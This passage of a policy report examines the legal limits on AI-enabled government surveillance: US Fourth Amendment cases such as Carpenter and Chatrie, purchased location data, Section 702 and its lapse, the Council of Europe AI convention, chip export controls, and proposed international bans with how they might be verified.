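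Europe's protections are weakest for protesters. Police first identified Glukhin by running a facial recognition search on pictures from Telegram, and Article 5 of the EU's AI Act doesn't cover searches of existing images. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in his case does cover them, because the Court condemned that search as well as the live tracking that followed.

In China, a 1989 law requires organisers to get police permission for a demonstration, and police very rarely grant it for a protest against the government. Marching without permission is illegal, so identifying the marchers is part of the police's ordinary duties and counts as public security. The police could then detain them for days without trial and would not have to tell them how they were found.

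## Limits in United States law

The United States has no national law on police use of face recognition and no general privacy law like those of the EU and China. The main limit on government surveillance is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which dates from 1791. Congress has added laws on particular kinds of data and on foreign intelligence, and some states have gone further. These rules restrict what officials may demand from a company much more than what they may buy from one. They hardly limit how programs may use the data afterwards.

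### The warrant rule and records that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police generally need a warrant from a judge or magistrate to search for evidence of a crime. To get one, they must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find such evidence, and the warrant must describe what they will search. Courts can exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but they usually admit it if officers relied in good faith on a warrant that turned out to be defective.

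These protections apply only if the police have carried out a "search". Since 1967 courts have asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people have no such expectation in the cheques they give a bank or the numbers they dial through a phone company, because they have chosen to reveal that information. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, would cover most of what people now keep on companies' servers if taken literally.

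*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police investigating a series of robberies obtained a suspect's phone-mast records without a warrant. The records located his phone an average of 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, because a phone goes almost everywhere with its owner and the records let police trace anyone's past movements, including those of people they did not suspect at the time.

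*Carpenter* didn't abolish the third-party doctrine, and some courts still apply it broadly. Fallon, a lawyer writing on data privacy, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records.

### Buying data instead of demanding it

An agency that wants phone locations can also buy them. Gravy Analytics, an American data broker, collected location signals from about a billion devices, and its subsidiary Venntel sold government agencies, including the immigration agency ICE, access to the data. The table shows the steps in such a purchase, from the phone to the analysis.

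| Step | Rule that applies or is missing |
|---|---|
| A weather app records a phone's position after the owner taps "allow" | Some states have consumer privacy laws, but there is no general federal one |
| The app's advertising partners pass the position and the phone's advertising number to a broker | A 1986 law stops phone companies volunteering customer records to the government, but generally does not cover brokers |
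| The broker sells access to an agency | A 2024 order from the Federal Trade Commission limits Gravy's sales of sensitive location data, with exceptions for law enforcement and national security |
| The agency searches the data without a warrant | The Supreme Court has never ruled on bought location data, so the main limits are the agency's own policies |
| An analyst asks which phones were at a mosque and where each one spends the night | The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts files on people's religious and political activity, but makes an exception for authorised law enforcement |
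| A program matches the home addresses to names and ranks the people | No federal law deals specifically with this step, and White House rules on "high-impact" AI exempt national-security systems |

Agencies do not need a judge's approval to buy location data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read Carpenter as requiring a warrant for data it buys. Internal policies have also proved weak. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had used purchased location data without completing the required privacy reviews.

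Agencies reasonably argue that buying data forces nobody to hand it over, and that advertisers, private investigators and foreign spies can buy much of the same data. They say it would be odd if the FBI were the only buyer that needed a judge's permission. Opponents answer that an advertiser cannot arrest anyone, and that someone who shares their location with a weather app has not agreed to tell the police where they pray. AI strengthens the opponents' case. An agency could do little with a billion location signals when it had to study them by hand, but a program can turn them into a list of names and addresses.

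### Chatrie v. United States

Police can also search by place, using a geofence warrant that orders a company to list the phones inside a marked area at a certain time. Google received its first in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In 2024, one federal appeals court held that geofence warrants are general warrants, which allow the kind of open-ended search that the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid, while another held that obtaining two hours of Google's location data was not a search.

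The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) settled part of the dispute. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and video showed that he had apparently been talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. They got a warrant for Google's Location History, which recorded a phone's position to within about 20 metres every two minutes or so. The search had three stages:

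1. Google gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery.
2. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, both inside and outside the circle.
3. The police picked three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie.

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, found that Location History was more precise than the records in Carpenter, logging a phone's location about 720 times a day. She also found that even two hours of this data could show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. The government argued that users had chosen to turn the service on. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly pressed them to do so, and that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves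 a similar choice.

Police1, which is written for law enforcement, explains in *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* that such searches are most useful to police when there is a crime but no suspect. Officers found nearly $100,000 in cash, a pistol and robbery notes in Chatrie's home, and they say he confessed. Fritze (2026), in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*, reports his lawyers' warning that the government could as easily draw the search area around "a church, a political rally, or a gun shop", examples that would worry both left and right.

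The police in this case had a warrant, and the Court left the appeals court to decide whether it was good enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought at least the last two stages of the search were unlawful, because officers chose whom to examine further without going back to the magistrate. They had first asked for more data on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected that the ruling was unlikely to help Chatrie, since the officers had relied on their warrant in good faith. He also called the procedure obsolete, because Google moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

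The Court's opinion does not mention purchases of location records. Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" these records from a company, and a government lawyer can argue that a purchase is not a demand. But she also wrote that using a phone normally does not amount to sharing private information to be "freely passed on to the government". If people have an expectation of privacy in the records themselves, it is hard to see why paying for them should remove it.

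Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. He would drop the reasonable-expectations test and ask whether the data belonged to Chatrie, as a diary would. He thought it did, because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it, and Google had promised to protect it. Under this approach, the legality of a government purchase of location data might depend on the app's terms, since an app whose terms allow it to sell the data has made no such promise. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court answered one privacy question, then dodged the big one*, a comment in a conservative outlet, argues that what the Court left open matters more than what it decided.

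### Number-plate networks

Courts have been more willing to accept number-plate readers, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed police to use records from four cameras on two bridges, but said that using a network with enough cameras could count as a search.

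In January 2026, a federal judge in Virginia considered a much larger network, Norfolk's more than 170 Flock cameras. Two residents had sued the city over the cameras, which had photographed one of them 526 times in four and a half months. The judge ruled for the city because the cameras did not capture enough to reveal the whole of a person's movements, but he accepted that a denser network might.

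| Case | Source of the records | Records per day | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter (2018) | Phone masts | 101 | Yes |
| Chatrie (2026) | Google Location History | 720 | Yes |
| Norfolk (2026) | Number-plate cameras | about 4 | No |

Chatrie, decided five months after the Norfolk ruling, weakens one of the grounds for it. There, Kagan rejected the idea that Fourth Amendment protection begins only once the government has collected a certain amount of data. A city can still point out that its cameras record only public roads, whereas people carry phones into bedrooms and doctors' offices, and Kagan relied on that difference too.

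Judging each network separately also becomes less realistic as police connect them. In 2021 a federal appeals court stopped a Baltimore programme that had filmed most of the city from aircraft. Each person appeared only as a dot, but officers could follow the dot to a house or match it with footage from cameras on the ground. The court considered what police could infer from the combined data, and AI makes combining data much easier. Four plate readings a day might reveal little alone but a great deal when combined with card payments and face recognition.

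### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Different rules apply to foreign intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally requires an order from a special court for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for individual orders when the target is a foreigner abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes how it worked:

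1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote rules for choosing targets, handling data about Americans and searching the results.
2. The surveillance court reviewed the rules and could approve them for up to a year.
3. The government ordered communications companies to help collect the targets' messages.
4. Agencies searched the stored messages under the approved rules.

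The government may not target Americans under Section 702. But when a foreign target writes to someone in Chicago, the agency gets both sides of the conversation, and officials can later search the database for that person's messages without a warrant. Critics call this a backdoor search, because the government would have needed a court order to intercept those messages directly.

Officials have good arguments for keeping these searches quick. National security officials and lawmakers in both parties say a warrant rule would slow or weaken intelligence work while threats from China and Iran are growing, according to Defense One (2026). The FBI has also argued that many searches are meant to protect the American being searched for, such as a victim of foreign hackers. It could not get a warrant in such a case because there is no probable cause to suspect the victim. A warrant rule could make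 an exception for victims and emergencies, and the dispute is partly about how wide that exception should be.

A federal oversight board agreed in 2023 that Section 702 was valuable, but its majority wanted a court to approve searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it unable to act as a body. Around the same time, a federal judge in New York released a ruling that such searches generally need a warrant, though she allowed the evidence in that case because officials had acted in good faith.

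The civil-liberties case against renewing Section 702 rests heavily on past abuse. More than two dozen groups wrote to congressional leaders on 12 November 2026 that officials had used the law to spy on protesters on the left and right, 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. The groups also said that AI makes it cheaper and easier to compile and analyse Americans' data "at scale".

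The FBI says it has fixed the problem, and its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that more than 99 per cent of its searches follow the rules. That figure can cover only the searches that the FBI records, so it would stay the same however many unrecorded searches analysts ran. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires, according to Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, which reposts a WIRED report.

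The court approved another year of surveillance anyway. Its ruling is still secret, although the administration's own deadline for publishing it passed on 13 September. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, the filters kept these searches out of audits and the yearly count. Outsiders cannot check how many there were.

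Language models could widen this gap. The special rules apply when an analyst searches for a term likely to identify a particular American, such as a name or an email address. An analyst with a language model could instead ask for all messages about a planned protest against a pipeline. The request names nobody, so it might not count as a search for an American, even if most of the people it found were Americans. The model could then summarise what each person had written. A rule designed for this would have to cover the results as well as the search terms, and require a record of each request to the model.

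### The law lapses and the surveillance continues

In 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 until 20 April 2026 without a warrant requirement. Trump asked for another 18 months and cited the military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026). Congress could not agree and twice postponed the deadline, first to 30 April and then to 12 June.

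On 29 April the House passed a bill renewing Section 702 until 2029. It required monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American and set criminal penalties for knowing violations, but it did not require warrants. It would also have barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone (*Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). Seven Republicans voted no. Democratic support had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal official from the housing-finance agency, to lead the intelligence services temporarily, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). A last attempt at an extension failed in the House on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

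The surveillance continued despite the lapse. The court had approved the rules for another year on 17 March, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits for doing so. Jay Clayton, who now leads the intelligence services, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies begin to refuse.

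After March the government will need individual court orders unless Congress acts. An executive order may be another way to avoid that requirement. In June two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to prepare one, "if necessary", to authorise surveillance that would fill the gap. A president who issued such an order would be claiming a power that Congress had let lapse, and the courts would probably have to decide whether he had it.

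### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Proposals to limit surveillance have come from both parties, but none of the federal ones below had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8035 | Renew Section 702 unchanged | Introduced in 2026 |
| S. 3893 | Require a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans, and narrow the range of companies that must help | Introduced in 2026 |
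| Surveillance Accountability Act (H.R. 8470) | Require probable cause before federal law enforcement gets Americans' private digital data | In a House committee since April 2026 |
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Stop agencies buying data that they would need a court order to demand | Passed the House 219–199 in 2024, but the Senate never voted |
| AI Guardrails Act | Bar the military from using AI for mass surveillance inside the country | Introduced in the Senate in March 2026 |

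Thomas Massie, a Republican who often opposes his party's leaders, sponsored the Surveillance Accountability Act. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, has for years led the Senate campaign to require warrants.

The AI Guardrails Act followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance. Existing law restricts the military less than people often assume. An 1878 act limits the use of soldiers to enforce civilian law, but another statute lets the armed forces give police any useful information they collect in normal operations. A ban on military AI surveillance would do little if the Pentagon could analyse bought data and label the work foreign intelligence, or if a civilian agency could run the same program.

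Supporters of such limits want to put them in the yearly defence bill because Congress nearly always passes it. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thinks a renewal of Section 702 can pass this year only as part of a bigger bill, and some lawmakers want to add it to the defence bill for 2027. Opponents say this would force members to choose between funding the military and getting a vote on warrants. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill's final text on 2 December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

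Some states have already acted. In 2025 Montana became the first to stop its own officials from buying certain personal data, including precise locations, that they would need a warrant to demand. Several states limit how long police may keep number-plate records:

- New Hampshire requires deletion within three minutes unless a plate matches a wanted list.
- Virginia allows 21 days for most records.
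- California has no such limit for most police forces, but since 2016 it has barred them from sharing the records with federal or out-of-state agencies.

A short limit on how long police can store drivers' routes does more than most other rules to prevent the tracking of innocent drivers, because nobody can search a route that has been deleted. It can also make crimes harder to solve, since police may not learn which car to look for until weeks after a murder, when the record may be gone. State laws don't bind federal agencies, so ICE can still buy location data from a phone in Montana.

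### What the November elections changed

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. From January they will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They have promised to investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. Because they will chair the committees, they will be able to order officials to testify and demand documents without the president's agreement.

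Passing laws is harder. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone is present. The Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

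Section 702 is an exception because inaction can help the side that wants change. If Congress passes no bill, the court's approval runs out in March and the government loses the programme. A president who wants to keep it may have to accept a warrant rule he would otherwise veto. Jim Himes, the Democrat due to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if the renewal waits until next year, so he wants to pass it before January. Wyden wants to wait, and told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform.

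The Democrats control the legislative calendar but are divided over surveillance. Warner and Himes have seen the programme's intelligence and think the country needs it, while the groups that signed the November letter think a hurried renewal would waste the best chance of a warrant rule in years. The elections also gave Democrats six more governorships, for a total of 30. Many of their candidates promised to act on digital surveillance, but the new governors and legislators have not yet taken office.

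## Treaties, export controls and proposed international bans

Congress can restrict the FBI but not the police in Cairo or Xinjiang. Treaties can place the same duties on many governments, though only on those that accept them. Export controls can deny equipment even to unwilling governments, but they fail if somebody else will sell it.

### The right to privacy in international law

The main worldwide rule on privacy is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations (UN) treaty in force since 1976 with more than 170 member states. It says that "no one shall be subjected to arbitrary or unlawful interference with his privacy". The Human Rights Committee, the 18 independent experts who monitor the treaty, holds that interference is unlawful if no law provides for it, and can be arbitrary even if a law does. In 1994, in a case about Tasmania's ban on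 sex between men, the committee added that interference must be necessary and proportionate to its purpose.

The test of legality, necessity and proportionality can be applied to the Egyptian system that Harrison and Wisniak describe. The system reportedly scans Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, WhatsApp, Viber and Instagram for 26 topics, including defamation of religion and calls for protests.

Legality requires a public law that is clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it. Egypt's constitution allows officials to monitor private communications only for a limited time and with a reasoned court order, and there is no suspect to name in an order for a program that scans everyone. The government could reply that public posts are not private communications, but that argument would not cover chats on WhatsApp and Viber.

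The necessity test requires a legitimate purpose that a milder method would not achieve. Catching people who plan bombings is a legitimate purpose, but the Covenant protects peaceful protest and most criticism of religion, so a search for those topics fails the test however accurate the program is. Even when searching for bombing plots, the government would have to explain why warrants against named suspects were not enough.

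Proportionality means weighing the gain against the harm. Suppose 40 million Egyptians use these platforms and 4,000 of them are planning violence. The program would examine 10,000 people for every one the police had reason to look for. A search of public pages for bomb-making instructions might still be proportionate, because it would intrude little on anyone else, but the 26-topic scan almost certainly would not be.

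States that fail the test face few consequences. The committee cannot enforce its findings, and it can hear complaints from individuals only against states that have accepted a separate protocol. Egypt, Iran, Britain and the United States have not accepted it. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but never ratified it, so it is not fully bound by it. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts, and has long argued that its duties under the Covenant do not cover people outside American territory.

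### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. Its preamble, in the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), opposes the use of AI "for repressive purposes", including unlawful surveillance and censorship. The articles that follow ban no particular system. They require each member state to:

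- keep the use of AI consistent with its human rights obligations, including privacy;
- assess and reduce the risks, and consider banning uses that it finds incompatible with human rights or democracy;
- make sure that officials document systems that could significantly affect people's rights, and that the people affected can learn enough to contest a decision;
- set up independent oversight, and report to the other members within two years and regularly after that.

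The duty to keep records could help someone like Nikolay Glukhin, who had no document to prove that the Moscow police had used face recognition.

Governments have a lot of freedom in how they meet these duties. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that the convention creates no new human rights and that existing laws may be enough to comply. It also distinguishes AI from simpler software that only follows rules written by people. Like the EU's AI Act, the convention might therefore fail to cover much of a system like the Xinjiang platform.

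The convention applies in full to public bodies and to companies working for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. The EU chose to apply the duties through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside it altogether. The explanatory report says that security work must still have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate under the human rights treaties a state has joined. The convention still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and the government is the first to judge whether it is. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from the Berlin research institute GPPi, concludes that the exemptions for security and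 private companies will probably make the convention less effective, but that such compromises made it easier for more countries to join. China took no part in the negotiations.

The convention is not yet in force. Albania became its 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Five signatories, including three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty, which then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to LexBlog. The EU ratified in May 2026, but it is not a member state of the Council. In mid-October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no other ratification. If four more signatories, three of them member states, had ratified on 10 December, the convention would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

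Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report, suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification may require a vote in parliament or new laws, and once the treaty takes effect, a conference of its members will start interpreting its vague duties. Until then, signatories have only a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and they already get credit for supporting it.

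### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has taken a stronger position, though not a binding one. Its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* says that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. All 193 countries that were then members adopted it, including China, Russia and Iran.

The recommendation is not binding, so no court can enforce it against a government, and a government can accept it while denying that its own cameras amount to mass surveillance. The vote therefore shows that governments don't want to defend mass surveillance openly, which may help campaigners, but it is weak evidence of what they would accept in a treaty with inspectors.

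### What export controls can stop

An export control requires companies to get a licence from their government before they sell certain things abroad. It can be based on the kind of goods, the customer or how powerful the product is.

| Control | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| On surveillance goods | A European company selling covert phone-tapping equipment to a repressive police force | Many ordinary cameras and general software, and sellers in other countries |
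| On named companies | American parts and software reaching a listed camera maker | Parts from elsewhere, and the listed company's own sales |
| On AI chips | Large purchases of the chips used to train the strongest models | Small models, and chips that buyers smuggle in or rent abroad |

**Surveillance goods.** The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 states to coordinate their export control lists. In 2012 and 2013 it added equipment for intercepting phone and internet traffic to its list. Russia belongs to it but China does not. Since 2021 the EU has also let its members require a licence for unlisted equipment designed for covert surveillance if the buyer may use it for internal repression. These controls can hurt sellers. German prosecutors investigated the spyware maker FinFisher for supplying Turkey without a licence, and the company went bankrupt in 2022. But buyers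 can turn to suppliers in other countries, as Pakistan did when it replaced a Canadian web filter with a Chinese one.

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In 2019 the department added 28 Chinese organisations over repression in Xinjiang, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Hikvision's revenue still rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, though its profit was about 12 billion yuan in both years. The listing may have raised Hikvision's costs, but the company kept selling cameras.

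The Canadian company Sandvine provides better evidence than Hikvision that export controls can have an effect. In February 2024 the US Commerce Department added Sandvine to its Entity List for supplying Egypt with technology for monitoring and censoring the web. The department removed it that October, after Sandvine changed its management and promised to leave 56 countries, including Egypt. The listing threatened Sandvine's whole business because the company relied on American technology and customers, whereas Hikvision has a huge market at home in China.

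Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It scores chips mainly by multiplying their speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers they calculate with. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The 2023 rules set the main limit at 4,800.

The United States has since both loosened and tightened its export controls. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

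On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. Lawmakers from both parties want to add further limits to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

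These limits do little against existing surveillance. The messages sent in a country of 50 million people come to 60 billion tokens a day, so a government would need to process about 700,000 tokens a second to read them all. If one H200 running a small model can read 10,000 tokens a second, about 70 chips would be enough. To read every message together with the ten before it, China would need about 21,000 chips, a seventh of the number approved for Tencent. Face recognition needs even less computing power.

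Amodei supports the limits because of what stronger AI might do. He calls blocking sales of chips and chip-making tools to the Chinese Communist Party "perhaps the most important single action we can take", and expects the critical period to be the next several years, while China cannot make enough advanced chips of its own. His company also competes with Chinese developers, who would have fewer chips under the limits. Supporters of sales argue that selling chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while a ban pushes China to develop its own.

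The evidence on chip controls is inconclusive. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Smuggling also weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

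There is little direct evidence that any export control has reduced surveillance. FinFisher's collapse and Sandvine's retreat show that controls can change what sellers do, but the two companies' former customers may have bought similar tools elsewhere.

### Proposals for new bans

In September 2025 two research and advocacy groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states agree never to permit. It calls for the agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

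Mass surveillance and social scoring appear in the Call's supporting material only as examples of what states might ban, because the organisers leave the final list to scientists and diplomats. Their workshops in five countries have so far pointed elsewhere. According to the organisers, the same six subjects came up at every one:

- help with making weapons of mass destruction;
- loss of control over AI;
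- cyberattacks;
- autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

A ban on mass manipulation might cover some state propaganda, but surveillance is not included. However, Global Partners Digital (2026), a campaign group, claims broad agreement among international bodies and civil society that biometric mass surveillance needs a red line. The difference may come from who took part in the discussions.

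Amodei proposes a norm that would begin with democracies drawing a hard line against using AI for mass surveillance of their own people or for mass propaganda. He doubts that American law already draws this line. He thinks the Constitution would probably let the government record every conversation on every street corner, and AI could then use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He supports new laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

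Democracies would then use that example "to create an international taboo against the worst abuses of powerful AI". He adds that large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda with powerful AI should in some cases count as crimes against humanity. The International Criminal Court can already try persecution as a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and connected with other crimes in the court's jurisdiction. But China, Russia and the United States have not joined the court, so classifying these uses of AI as crimes against humanity would not by itself expose their officials to trial there.

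His line for democracies also leaves a gap, because it forbids mass surveillance of their own citizens but does not clearly forbid mass surveillance of foreigners. It would do little for a person in Cairo whose messages an American agency reads, and other governments could fairly ask why the taboo should apply only to how they treat their own people.

### States that would refuse to sign

The governments most likely to break a ban on mass surveillance have the least reason to sign it. The Call's organisers answer that even rival states "share a common interest in avoiding disasters that would transcend their borders". That is a good argument for banning engineered viruses, which would kill people in every country, but a much weaker one for banning surveillance, where the government gets the benefit and its own citizens bear most of the harm. This may also help explain why surveillance dropped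 out of the workshops' list.

The organisers' stronger argument is that a treaty can work without the largest powers. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 went ahead without the United States, Russia or China, and the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. A government that feels threatened may likewise leave a surveillance ban or invoke the ban's security exemption.

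An export ban on surveillance AI would still reach many sellers even if China and the United States did not join. Companies from those two countries made 465 of the 1,636 deals that Beraja and colleagues counted for 2008 to 2021, so a ban by every other exporting country would have covered about 72 per cent of the deals. Some buyers would switch to Chinese or American suppliers, but they would have fewer to choose from, and American companies would face pressure to stop selling too.

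### Checking a ban on software

A ban on using AI for repression would be harder to verify than limits on missiles or uranium, which inspectors can count or weigh. Police can use the same cameras and computers to find a stolen car or a protest organiser. The only difference may be a watchlist file or one sentence of instructions to a language model, which officials can delete before an inspector arrives.

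The Call's organisers propose an international body, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectors, that would write standard tests and check whether AI systems comply. They point out that the body enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Such a body could test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before release. It would have more trouble with surveillance, because the harm depends on how the police use a system, and the system itself may be ordinary.

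Treaties without inspectors can fail badly. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for nearly two decades after joining it. Western governments learned the programme's full extent only after scientists defected. Surveillance is harder to hide in one respect, because it affects so many people. Outsiders have learned much from leaked files and a copy of the Xinjiang police app, though usually years later.

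A treaty could also let its court assume that police used face recognition whenever they trace a peaceful protester and cannot show how they did it. The judges in Glukhin's case made the same assumption about him.

Stronger checks would give one more organisation access to the same private information, because inspectors would need to see watchlists, search records and perhaps the messages themselves to be sure that nobody is searching for dissidents. A body with that access to every country's police would come close to the worldwide monitoring that Bostrom discussed, with the same risk of abuse. Tracking AI chips is less intrusive, but a chip's location does not show what it is being used for. Nvidia now requires some overseas data-centre companies to verify where its chips are.

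With random checks, inspectors would need to see fewer records. If 1 per cent of a police force's searches are illegal, inspectors who read 300 randomly chosen entries from its search log have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one illegal search (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), whether the log has 100,000 entries or 10 million. An independent body inside the country could read the entries and publish only the totals, so no foreign inspector would see a name. Random checks work only if the log includes every search, and the FBI's records reportedly did not.
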